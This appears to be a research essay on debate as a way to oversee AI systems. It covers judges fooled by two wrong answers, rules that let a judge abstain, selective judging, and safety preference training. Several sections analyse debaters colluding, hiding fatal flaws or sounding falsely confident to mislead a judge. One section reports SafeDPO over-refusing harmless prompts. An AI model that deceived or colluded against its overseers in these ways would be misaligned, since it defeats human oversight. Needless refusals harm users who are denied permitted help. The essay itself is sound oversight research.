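Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge sees two confident debaters, each answering the other's objections, and concludes that one of them must be right. In consultancy nobody answers objections, so the judge stays more sceptical. The judge's conclusion in debate would be the same mistake as ignoring the 93% chance that neither answer is right, except that here nobody told the judge to assume one side was right.

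Their own preliminary data suggest a somewhat different explanation, which is that judges are biased toward ruling both solutions correct. A judge who thinks one debater must be right would usually accept only one of the two programs.

The 90% false positive rate may help to distinguish these explanations. Elasky and Nakasako put the debaters' accuracy on the programming tasks at close to 84%. If this is how often each debater was right, and both were right in 82% of rounds, then exactly one was right in about 4% of rounds and both were wrong in about 14%. A judge that accepted exactly one program whenever both were wrong, and the wrong program whenever only one was wrong, would accept only 56% of the wrong programs. So if the 90% counts each wrong program separately, the judge must often have accepted both wrong programs in a round. If it counts rounds in which the judge accepted any wrong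 program, either explanation fits.

A habit of accepting both answers would also be easy to miss on these tasks. A judge who accepted every program without reading it would give the right verdict in 82% of rounds, and would fail only in the rounds where oversight was needed. On the ARC-AGI puzzles with the Qwen models, the same habit would give the right verdict only in the 6% of rounds where both solutions were right.

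Some AI judges lean toward accepting answers even when there is no debate. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of single solutions and found that roughly 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because a judge that sees mostly wrong answers has more chances to accept one by mistake.

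### Whether the judge was too weak

GPT-5-nano rejected both wrong programs 62% of the time under consultancy but 11% of the time under debate. It is a small model, and a better judge might have noticed the bugs, but weakness alone can't explain the drop. A more plausible explanation is that weak judges are especially easy to mislead in a debate.

Some support for this comes from experiments where one side was always right. Carro and colleagues found that debate reduced the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. The pattern isn't fully consistent, since the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, which is much more capable than Gemma, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop wasn't statistically significant.

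*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that debate gives models a reason to persuade the judge, which may not always help find the truth. A weak judge is presumably the easiest to persuade of something false.

Later work by Elasky and Nakasako, with Goyal, also favours this explanation. They found that proposer-critic debate reduced false positives for some stronger judges, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate improves on consultancy only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. Those debates concerned one solution at a time, so they don't show what a stronger judge would do with two wrong ones.

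### Whether the debaters argued badly

The February experiment used ordinary models with no debate training. When both programs are wrong, each debater could in principle find the bug in the other's program, and the judge would then have good reasons to fail both. A debater that misses the bug, or mentions it only in passing, gives the judge much less evidence that the other program is wrong.

The debaters also had little reason to attack each other, because the rules allowed both to win. Two debaters with similar wrong programs could agree, and the judge would see two apparently independent endorsements. Elasky and Nakasako list debates in which the two sides have an incentive to disagree as a next step.

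Untrained debaters may also hide their uncertainty. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* found that models became more overconfident after hearing counterarguments, when they should have become less sure. If both debaters sound more certain as the debate goes on, their confidence gives the judge no hint that both are wrong.

Researchers at New York University also had trouble with prompted debaters. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who couldn't program judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The researchers dropped the project in that form mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus didn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Debaters that choose their own answers may not have this problem, because a model that believes its wrong program works can defend it sincerely.

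Debate training might help when both answers are wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that it made a model less likely to learn to fool the judge, but their judge ruled on one solution at a time. Training could also make debaters better at defending wrong programs, and it is unclear which effect would be larger in these rounds. Results could differ in less structured debates, such as the free-form debates that Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) studied in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

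### Choosing the best of four speeches

As an easier substitute for training, Elasky and Nakasako had a debater write four versions of each speech and use the one that scored highest, without changing its solution. If better speeches help debate more than they help consultancy, training debaters might also help debate more.

On the ARC-AGI puzzles, this raised verdict accuracy under debate by 2.8 to 7.5 points with the GPT-5 models and by 0.4 to 6.8 points with the Qwen models. Under consultancy, the change ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 0.4. The clearest case was one-solution debate with the GPT-5 models:

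| | One speech | Best of four speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 72.6% | 80.1% |
| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% |

This was the only one of the 16 conditions in which debate beat consultancy. The improvement came from the false positive rate, which fell by 14.7 points under debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that this may be because debate speeches vary more in quality, so there is more to gain from picking the best.

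These gains provide little evidence about how a judge handles two wrong answers. Elasky and Nakasako compared how much the selection helped debate with how much it helped consultancy in eight cases. All four cases with a single solution showed a significant difference, which favoured debate in the two on puzzles and slightly favoured consultancy in the two on programming tasks. None of the four cases with two solutions showed a significant difference.

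Selection can't repair a wrong program, because the solutions are already final. When both programs are wrong, it could at most make each debater's criticism of the other more convincing than its defence of itself. But a selection rule that favours persuasive speeches might make both the criticism and the defence more convincing.

### A debate that made acceptance stricter

Debate doesn't always make judges accept more wrong answers. *VeRA* (2026) used debate to check 195 candidate answers to 58 problems, and compared the results with those of a single GPT-5.2 judge. The figures are averages over three runs:

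| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Accepted answers that were right | 55.1% | 92.5% |

The counts imply that 58 of the answers were right and 137 were wrong. The single judge therefore accepted about 18% of the wrong answers, and debate accepted about 2%. Debate also rejected fewer right answers, so the difference isn't simply due to a stricter standard for accepting answers.

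The agents in *VeRA* argued about whether one answer was correct, so one of the two positions was always true. The system also required the evidence to reach a threshold before it accepted an answer. Part of the improvement over a single judge may come from extra computation, since debate used up to 25 model calls per answer and the judge used one. Because there was on average one right answer per problem, the results may include few or no problems for which every candidate was wrong.

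Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias* that people checking an AI system's answers, without any debate, grew more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. The same could happen to a person judging a debate between two wrong answers. But the 90% false positive rate came from an AI judge, and only a similar experiment with people would show whether debate misleads them as badly.

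## Letting the judge refuse both answers

A judge who suspects that both debaters are wrong can avoid endorsing a false answer by endorsing neither. Developers can go some way towards allowing this by changing the rules to let a debater argue that nobody can answer the question, or to let the judge abstain, which means accepting none of the answers offered.

The claim that nobody can answer a question is an answer, and it can be false. If one debater says the capital of Australia is Sydney and the other says nobody can know what it is, both are wrong. A judge who abstains, by contrast, makes no claim about whether the question has an answer.

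Allowing ties is not enough, because a tie means only that two answers seem equally good. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, and one debater says Sydney and the other says Toronto, Sydney is the better answer because it is at least in Australia, but the judge should still accept neither.

### Debaters who admit ignorance

Irving and colleagues proposed that judges reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it also shows that the ignorance is justified. They feared that otherwise, questions too hard to answer would produce wrong answers that nobody could tell from true ones. In their vacation debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali. Alice would then need to name an advantage of Alaska that the person can't weigh against it, and Bob would win if she couldn't.

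The paper illustrates the idea with a game in which two players take turns and the final position has a number. One player, High, wants a large number, and the other, Low, wants a small one. The debaters disagree about whether best play leads to 4 or less, and they have time to play only two moves.

- In one version, Low can reply to High's first move by steering the game to a 4 or a 2. This proves that the result is at most 4. Some lines of play take three moves, but Low can avoid them, so High can't justify a plea of ignorance.
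- In another version, High's first move leaves Low with two replies. One ends the game at 10, which is bad for Low, and the other leads to a position where High has to move again. Low chooses the second, time runs out, and High has shown that two moves can't settle the question. A third move would have shown that the answer is 5.

A debater can justify ignorance about a longer game in the same way. If the debate allows 100 moves, Alice can say that the game will take longer than that and then try to prolong it while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her claim fails. Alice has to be able to force Bob into a long game, so the existence of long games isn't enough. In Go, for example, people have constructed games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves, but professional games rarely last more than 400.

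Debaters need to justify pleas of ignorance because a judge who accepted every plausible plea would make debate useless. A debater that answers the question wins about half the time against an equal opponent, while one that pleads ignorance would always win, so both would soon plead ignorance about everything. Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice this failure. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater should admit ignorance but its opponent can't win by saying so. Debates between two wrong answers could easily fail this way.

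Justifying ignorance is also harder outside games. Alice can prove that a game is too long by surviving for 100 moves, but a debater that fails to explain a physical effect has shown only that it couldn't find the explanation.

A debater also can't admit ignorance it doesn't recognize, as when it sincerely believes that Australia's capital is Sydney. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether language models decline to answer when they should. Models were usually right to decline when they did, but they often answered when they should have declined. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones. Newer models may have improved, but these results suggest that developers can't rely on debaters to admit ignorance.

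### When the judge should refuse

The judge's own decision to refuse depends on what is at stake. Suppose that accepting a right answer gains *g*, accepting a wrong one loses *l*, and refusing gains and loses nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, accepting it is worth on average

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

This is at least zero when

*p* ≥ *l* / (*l* + *g*)

So the judge should accept an answer only if its probability of being right reaches *l*/(*l* + *g*). The bar rises with the harm that a wrong answer would do:

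| Loss from a wrong answer, if a right one gains 1 | Lowest probability at which to accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

If accepting a wrong answer loses 2 and accepting a right one gains 1, the bar is 67%. In the earlier example, a judge who assumed that one side was right reported 71% for an answer whose real probability was 5%. That report clears the bar, and the judge expects to gain 5/7 − 2 × 2/7, or about 0.14, but accepting such answers would lose 1.85 on average.

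The option to refuse does little to help a judge who still assumes that one debater is right. If the chance that either debater is right is below 67%, even 100% confidence in one debater over the other doesn't justify choosing an answer.

According to Irving and colleagues, a debate isn't working if the judge's opinion, asked for after each statement, keeps swinging from one side to the other until the end. A judge could treat such swings as a reason to refuse both answers. Stable opinions are less informative, because a judge can prefer the same wrong answer from start to finish.

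The formula also assumes that refusing costs nothing, which is unrealistic when doing nothing has consequences of its own.

### A sunken ship and two improbable explanations

English courts have faced the same problem. In August 1978 the *Popi M*, a run-down cargo ship built in 1952, was crossing the Mediterranean in calm seas when water poured into its engine room through a hole in its side. The ship sank in deep water. The owners claimed on their insurance, which covered losses caused by "perils of the sea".

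The owners said the ship had hit a submerged submarine. The insurers blamed worn-out plating. After a 12-day hearing, the trial judge, Bingham, considered the submarine extremely improbable and the insurers' explanation at least as improbable. He found for the owners, and three appeal judges upheld his decision, but one of them, May, called the submarine a "red herring", according to *Table Tennis for Marine Lawyers*, a law journal article.

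The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reversed the decision in *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985). Lord Brandon wrote that Bingham had wrongly thought himself "compelled to choose between two theories" and should have considered a "third alternative", that the evidence left the cause in doubt. If it did, the owners had to lose, because they had the burden of proving that a peril of the sea had more likely than not sunk the ship. The insurers didn't have to prove anything, even though they had offered their own explanation.

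The court gave no figures, but suppose we use the earlier ones, 5% for the submarine and 2% for worn plating. A judge who considered only those two explanations would put the submarine at 71%, well above the 50% the owners needed to win a civil claim, even though its actual probability would be only 5%.

The burden of proof also determines the outcome when the court rejects both explanations. The court still has to decide whether the insurers pay for the ship, and if it remains in doubt, the side with the burden loses.

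Developers could use the same rule in a debate by placing the burden on the debater who proposes an answer. If the judge remained in doubt, the other debater would win, and the game would still be zero-sum. The other debater would benefit from creating doubt, even about a right answer. When both debaters propose answers, both carry the burden, and the rules have to specify what each receives if neither meets it.

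### Making both debaters lose

The most direct penalty for two wrong answers is to make both debaters lose. This strengthens the incentive to be right. As before, count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, let *p* now be the chance that a right answer beats a wrong one, and let *r* be the share of opponents that give the right answer. Without refusals, a right answer earned 2*p* − 1 more than a wrong one. Suppose the judge now refuses a fraction *f* of debates between two wrong answers and never refuses when either answer is right. The advantage of being right becomes

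(2*p* − 1) + (1 − *r*)*f*

If *p* is 80%, *f* is 50% and almost no opponent is right, the advantage rises from 0.6 to 1.1.

But the game is no longer zero-sum, and the debaters now share an interest in keeping the judge from refusing. One alignment researcher has described how this could stop a debater from pointing out a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Suppose two debaters are evenly matched. If one of them raises the flaw, it confuses the judge 10% of the time, and the judge refuses both answers. The other 90% of the time, its chance of winning goes up from 50% to 55%. Overall, it wins 49.5% of the time and loses 40.5% of the time. Its average payoff depends on what a refusal is worth:

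| | Says nothing | Raises the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is a draw | 0 | +0.09 |
| Refusal is a loss for both | 0 | −0.01 |

If both debaters lose when the judge refuses both answers, a debater does better to keep quiet about a flaw that would lead to a refusal. Two debaters who know that both their answers are wrong have a similar reason to criticise each other gently, because a judge who sees how bad one answer is may start to doubt the other.

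### Treating a refusal as a draw

Counting a refusal as a draw, worth 0 to each side, keeps the game zero-sum, but it also gives a losing debater a reason to make the judge refuse. Suppose a debater with a wrong answer faces an opponent who has the right one and is 80% likely to win. The first debater's expected payoff is −0.6. If it can cast enough doubt on both answers that the judge refuses half the time, its expected payoff rises to −0.3 and its opponent's falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The opponent has an equally strong incentive to clear up the confusion, so the tactic's success depends largely on whether doubt is easier to create than to remove. The judge could limit the tactic by refusing only after finding a specific flaw in each answer.

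Irving and colleagues discuss a related problem with judges declaring only wins or losses. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A losing debater may likewise gamble on a misleading argument. They suggest that the judge could give one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other the negative of that score. A debater heading for a score of −0.2 would gain much less from forcing a draw than one heading for −1. However, the judge would have to supply more information, and the scores would still be relative.

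Draws could also reduce the reward for style in early training. In the earlier example of 100,000 debates, confident wrong answers won 9,980 more debates against hesitant wrong answers than they lost, while the net gain for right answers was only 120. If the judge refused every debate between two wrong answers, the net gain for confidence would disappear. But the AI judge in Elasky and Nakasako's programming experiment failed both wrong programs only 62% of the time, even under consultancy. At that rate, confident wrong answers would still have a net gain of about 3,800. The judge would have to refuse almost 99% of these debates for right answers to have the larger net gain.

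### Letting both debaters win

If the rules allow both debaters to win, they may do better by endorsing each other. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores -1, and the judge accepts 90% of the answers that both debaters support. A debater that endorses a wrong answer scores 0.8 on average, while one that attacks it and wins 80% of the time scores 0.6. This is a version of the collusion that Irving and colleagues warned about when they considered rewarding both sides for honesty.

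A judge could instead rule on each answer separately, as in Elasky and Nakasako's programming experiment. But a debater rewarded only for its own answer gains nothing by criticising the other debater's. Elasky and colleagues abandoned a format with two proposers for this reason.

In an online discussion in 2026, they described a mixed payoff for their proposer-critic debates. When the proposer and the critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When the two agree, both lose if they are wrong, and otherwise neither gains or loses. Another debate researcher objected that the format didn't sound adversarial and seemed more like a grader with some extra structure. In reply, they agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models with both mixed and zero-sum payoffs, though this might be expensive.

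The mixed payoff removes the gain from mutual endorsement. Suppose each reward or penalty is one point, and the judge accepts 90% of the wrong answers that both sides support. A critic that endorses a wrong answer loses 0.1 points on average, so it should object whenever its chance of winning is above 45%. But if the judge decides whether both sides are wrong, two debaters who have agreed on a wrong answer still share an incentive to hide the error.

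Debaters can cooperate even when the payoff is zero-sum. If one person thinks a box contains chocolates and an enemy thinks the chocolates are poisoned, both want the first person to eat them. Similarly, two debaters could both welcome a confusing argument if each expected to win the judge over. This is less likely when the debaters are copies of one model and share most of their beliefs.

Developers could avoid many of these problems by keeping refusals out of training. The judge would always pick a winner to determine the rewards, and would separately decide whether anyone should act on the winning answer. The debaters would then have no reason to cause or prevent a refusal. But they would also have no extra reason to avoid debates in which both are wrong, and the judge would have to recognise such debates without much help from them.

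### Whether AI judges use the option

AI judges seldom decline to choose between two answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) gave 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers to GPT-5 and let it choose A, B or a tie. It declared a tie on 3.9% of the pairs. When it scored each answer separately on a scale of 0 to 100, 59.8% of the same pairs tied. In the study's main benchmark, 16.1% of pairs tied on the reference scores used in place of the truth.

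GPT-5's tendency to pick a winner was useful for ranking answers. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both answers the same score when it rated them separately, although the reference scores favoured one. When it compared these answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. But picking the better answer doesn't show that it is good enough to accept.

The separate scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the agreement therefore came from recognising which prompts had poor answers overall. A judge needs this information to decide whether to refuse both answers, and a direct comparison discards it.

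A judge could also refuse when its confidence is low, but in several experiments confidence hardly distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. They showed each pair in both orders and required a choice each time. On 24–45% of the pairs, the model chose a different passage when the order changed. In about three quarters of these cases, it gave its choice a probability above 95% both times.

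When the models chose the same passage in both orders, they were right 85–93% of the time. But their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. On one of the two datasets, Llama's averaged 98.1% for right choices and 97.8% for wrong ones. So a verdict that changes with the order is a better reason to refuse than low confidence, at least for models this small.

The same models were also reluctant to reject a passage judged alone. When they had to call each passage relevant or not relevant, they rated 19–45% of passages higher than human assessors did and only 2–11% lower. A "neither" option might not change much, because such a judge would first have to recognise that both answers fail.

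*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested larger judges on pairs of chatbot answers. It measured how often a randomly chosen right verdict came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. When the judges stated their confidence in words, the figure was 45–50%. It was 69–82% when confidence was calculated from the probabilities the judges assigned to each choice, averaged over both orders of the answers. For example, if a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, which correctly indicates doubt.

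### Keeping only the verdicts a judge is sure of

Even an imperfect measure of confidence can support a statistical guarantee if researchers test it on enough examples with known answers. In selective judging, an AI judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, and researchers set the threshold to limit the error rate among the verdicts it gives. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a version for comparing pairs of answers:

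1. They collect a calibration set, typically of 500 pairs, for which they know which answer people prefer.
2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each pair. To estimate its confidence, it imitates up to five human annotators, using examples of their past choices, and measures how far they agree.
3. The researchers start with a very high threshold and lower it gradually. At each step they calculate an upper limit on the error rate, allowing for chance, and they stop before this limit exceeds their target.
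4. On new pairs, the judge gives a verdict if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise it passes the pair to a stronger model with its own threshold. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the system abstains.

In one test on chatbot answers, Jung and colleagues aimed for 85% agreement with people. Their system gave verdicts on 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time.

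SCOPE uses a simple budget to set its threshold. With a target error rate of 10%, each right verdict on the calibration set adds 0.1 to the budget and each wrong one takes away 0.9. The researchers choose the most permissive threshold that leaves at least 1 in the budget. If the judge gives 200 verdicts, 19 errors are acceptable, since 181 × 0.1 − 19 × 0.9 = 1, but 20 are too many. Across four judges, the results were:

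| Benchmark | Error rate with a verdict on every pair | Share of pairs with a verdict at a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22–27% | 25–54% |
| RewardBench | 12–24% | 59–98% |
| Chatbot Arena | 20–25% | 43–58% |

These guarantees concern which answer people prefer. If the answers are Sydney and Toronto, almost everyone would prefer Sydney, so a good judge would be confident, give its verdict and count as correct. It would be more likely to abstain between two equally good explanations of why Canberra became the capital.

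Jung and colleagues found that their system abstained more on close comparisons. On pairs where it abstained, an average of 81.5% of human annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90.2% on pairs where it gave a verdict. But two wrong answers needn't be close, so such a system might still choose between them.

Passing the difficult pairs to a person doesn't necessarily help either. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), an uncertain judge returns both A and B and leaves the decision to a human. Returning both means that either could be the better answer, so the person still has to choose between the same two options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees from two candidates to larger sets.

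*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah et al., 2026) applies selective judging to absolute verdicts. Its judge decides whether a single factual answer is correct. If it isn't confident enough, it searches the web and tries again, and abstains only if it is still unsure. If it called both debaters' answers incorrect, it would truly be refusing both.

With a target error rate of 20%, searching increased the share of questions on which one judge gave verdicts from 7% to 82% in a set of search-engine questions. Judges gave far fewer verdicts under stricter targets. At 5%, no judge gave verdicts on more than 2% of the questions in HotpotQA, which often require combining several facts. But for 14–29% of answers, the search results made the judge less certain.

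The target covers "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts together, so when most answers are wrong, a judge can meet it even if few of the answers it accepts are right. Suppose the judge rules on 1,000 answers, of which 50 are right. It calls 150 correct, but only 40 of them are, and 10 of the 850 it calls incorrect are right. That makes 120 errors, a rate of 12%, which is below the 20% target. But only 27% of the answers it accepted are right, far below the 67% that the refusal rule would require in the earlier example. Researchers could fix this by setting the threshold from the "correct" verdicts alone, though they would need enough right answers in the calibration set.

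All these methods also assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues' guarantee still held when they calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, but those chatbots weren't being trained against the judge. Training rewards debaters for arguments that convince the judge, so a threshold set on earlier debates may be too low for later ones.

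## When both proposed actions are unsafe

If one debater says the capital of Australia is Sydney and the other says Toronto, the judge can reject both answers and lose little by leaving the question open. When the debaters propose actions instead, rejecting both also has consequences, and these may be worse than those of either plan.

True statements are also less useful in a debate over actions. In the hospital example, the debater who wants to cut power to every server can truthfully say that this will stop the intruder within a minute. The one who wants to hand control to an untested AI agent can truthfully say that intensive care will keep its power. Both plans are still unsafe, and even if the judge correctly picks the less harmful one, it could kill a patient.

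### One debate per action

Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate for each action of a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, because the system can choose its next action only after taking the last one. They also say that if Bob writes an answer that is too long to show the judge in full and would have bad consequences, Alice can warn the judge while most of it stays hidden. They add that this works only if their claims about the safety of debate are true. An opponent could warn about a long plan in the same way.

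But Alice has a reason to give the warning only if it hurts Bob's plan more than her own. Suppose cutting the power has an 8% chance of killing a patient and using the AI agent has a 20% chance. Six percentage points of each risk come from taking the patient monitors offline for ten minutes, which both plans would do. A judge who knows about the monitors compares 8% with 20%, while one who doesn't compares 2% with 14%. Cutting the power looks 12 points safer either way, so neither debater gains by mentioning the monitors.

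The judge still needs to know about risks that both actions share. If the hospital's limit is a 3% chance of a death, cutting the power seems acceptable only because both debaters kept quiet about one of these risks.

Separate debates can also miss harm that builds up. Five actions that each carry an independent 2% risk would all pass the 3% limit, but together they carry a risk of almost 10%. An early action can also remove safe options, leaving only unsafe plans for the next debate.

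### A limit and a default action

The default action is what happens if the judge refuses both plans. Suppose the hospital's default is to keep everything running and watch the intruder. How dangerous that is depends on what the intruder is doing:

| Chance that a patient dies | Intruder is copying files | Intruder is about to shut down drug pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | 8% | 8% |
| Give the AI agent control | 20% | 20% |
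| Default: keep running and watch | 0.5% | 30% |

If the intruder is only copying files, the judge should refuse both plans, even though cutting the power is clearly the better one. If the drug pumps are about to stop, refusing is the worst of the three options, so the judge should cut the power, although 8% is far above the limit. The earlier rule for refusing can't distinguish these cases because it is based on the assumption that a refusal gains and loses nothing.

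Comparing the plans with the default tells the staff what to do now, and the limit tells them whether to keep looking for something better. Isolating the infected machines would carry a risk of only 0.2%, but nobody has proposed it. Suppose that, with the pumps in danger, the staff could spend a few minutes searching for another plan. The delay adds 2 percentage points of risk, and the search finds the safe plan with probability *q*. If it fails, they cut the power. Searching first is better when

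2 + 0.2*q* + 8(1 − *q*) < 8

which holds if *q* is above about 26%.

The judge needs to know how dangerous the default of waiting is, but the debaters are a poor source for this. If both debaters lose when the judge refuses both actions, each gains when the judge overestimates the danger of waiting, and neither has a reason to defend waiting.

### Unsafe pairs in preference training

Developers met the same problem when they trained chatbots on people's choices. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes how annotators wrote a prompt and chose the better of two responses. For the safety data, Meta told them to focus on adversarial prompts, and it also collected labels showing which responses were safe:

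| Preferred response | Other response | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |

Meta left out any pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Of the remaining pairs with at least one unsafe response, about two thirds had two. That share would presumably be much lower for ordinary prompts.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair of unsafe responses trains the reward model only to score one above the other. Meta therefore added a term based on the safety labels to the training loss. This raised the share of unsafe responses that the reward model detected from 73.0% to 90.4%.

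When Meta trained the chatbot itself, it used a lower cutoff, treating responses with safety scores below 0.15 as unsafe. At that cutoff, 89% of the responses the model flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe responses.

Meta also found that its reward scores agreed well with people's ratings of answers on a seven-point scale, even though the scores were learned from comparisons. Such scores can therefore carry some absolute information in practice, but they don't show where "unsafe" begins.

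### How Safe RLHF fixes the zero point

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) made the boundary between safe and unsafe responses part of the scoring system. Crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness choices trained a reward model, and the harmlessness choices and safety labels trained a separate cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores.

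For a pair of responses, let *C*₁ be the cost of the one that people judged more harmful and *C*₂ the cost of the other. The labels *s*₁ and *s*₂ are +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The loss, which training averages over all pairs, is

−log σ(*C*₁ − *C*₂) − log σ(*s*₁*C*₁) − log σ(*s*₂*C*₂)

The first term depends only on the difference between the costs. The other two are small when harmful responses have costs above zero and harmless ones have costs below it. The score pairs (3, 1) and (−3, −5), which comparisons alone can't tell apart, now give very different losses:

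| Costs | Comparison term | Label terms if both are harmful | Label terms if both are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 4.36 |
| −3 and −5 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 0.06 |

Dai and colleagues show that the labels still fit the Bradley-Terry model. They imagine a response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labelling a response harmful means judging it more harmful than this imaginary one, so every response is compared with the same fixed point.

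Safe RLHF trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost, a measure of harm, below a limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Harmlessness improved much less when the cost came from a safety classifier trained on labels alone, without comparisons between responses. A judge of plans may likewise need an absolute verdict to decide whether each plan is acceptable and a relative one to choose among the acceptable plans.

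The limit on average cost lets safe responses offset a very harmful one, a weakness that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls "safety compensation". If nine responses have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that comparisons outweigh labels in training Safe RLHF's cost model, because six responses to a prompt give 15 comparisons but only six labels. The paper reports that the cost model classified a harmless response about a jailbreak scene in a book as unsafe, and it replaces that model with one trained by supervised learning. The counting argument is weakened by the fact that Safe RLHF's loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison, which gives 30 label terms for the 15 comparisons.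 The cost model can also rank two harmless responses while keeping both costs below zero. But the 30 terms repeat the same six labels, so they contain less independent information than their number suggests.

Without the label terms, nothing in the loss places zero at the boundary between safe and harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trained its cost model on comparisons alone but still treated costs above zero as harmful. A statistical guarantee that costs stay below zero then ensures safety only to the extent that zero happens to fall near the real boundary.

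### Throwing out pairs of unsafe responses

Several newer methods keep such pairs out of the comparisons. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They start with people's choices of the more helpful response and apply three rules:

1. If the preferred response is safe, they keep the pair.
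2. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two.
3. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, use the same rules, and their mathematics shows why a penalty for harm can't replace the third one. Give each response a reward *r* for helpfulness and subtract a penalty *C* if it is unsafe. When both are unsafe, the difference between them is

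(*r*₁ − *C*) − (*r*₂ − *C*) = *r*₁ − *r*₂

The penalty cancels, however large it is, just as the risk from the monitors cancelled in the hospital debate. The model then learns from the pair only which unsafe response is more helpful, and for a dangerous request that is often the more harmful one.

Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game:

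| Method | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness choices | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

The second method leaves out every pair of unsafe responses, yet it is far less safe than SafeDPO. Most of SafeDPO's advantage therefore comes from pairs with one safe response, from which the model learns what to do instead. Similarly, a debate designer who ignored rounds with two unsafe plans would avoid rewarding an unsafe plan, but the debaters would learn nothing from those rounds about finding a safe one.

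SafeDPO also refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, likewise found that SafeDPO was very safe but often refused harmless requests and gave lower-quality answers. They report that their own training method mostly avoids these problems. BSO improved both safety and helpfulness compared with SafeDPO on two small models, but raising its safety penalty too far made the model less safe as well as less helpful.

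Other developers start from a larger set of responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports generating responses with five open models and filtering them so that the preferred one was always safe. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a rule that favours informative, clearly harmless responses over terse refusals. If no candidate is clearly unsafe, the rule rejects the unhelpful response with the worst trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

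SafeDPO's theory assumes that every prompt has a safe response that the original model might give. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because the model can always refuse. Refusing is usually safe when a chatbot gets a dangerous request. But the assumption fails for the hospital when the drug pumps are about to stop, because refusing both plans then carries a 30% risk of a death.

### Who sets the limit

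In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers labeled responses using the researchers' 14 categories, and their agreement rate on safety was only 66.53%. The cost model built from these labels put responses on the correct side of zero about 86% of the time in a test across all three rounds. The labels give the scale a fixed zero, but its position depends on what the researchers and crowdworkers considered harmful.

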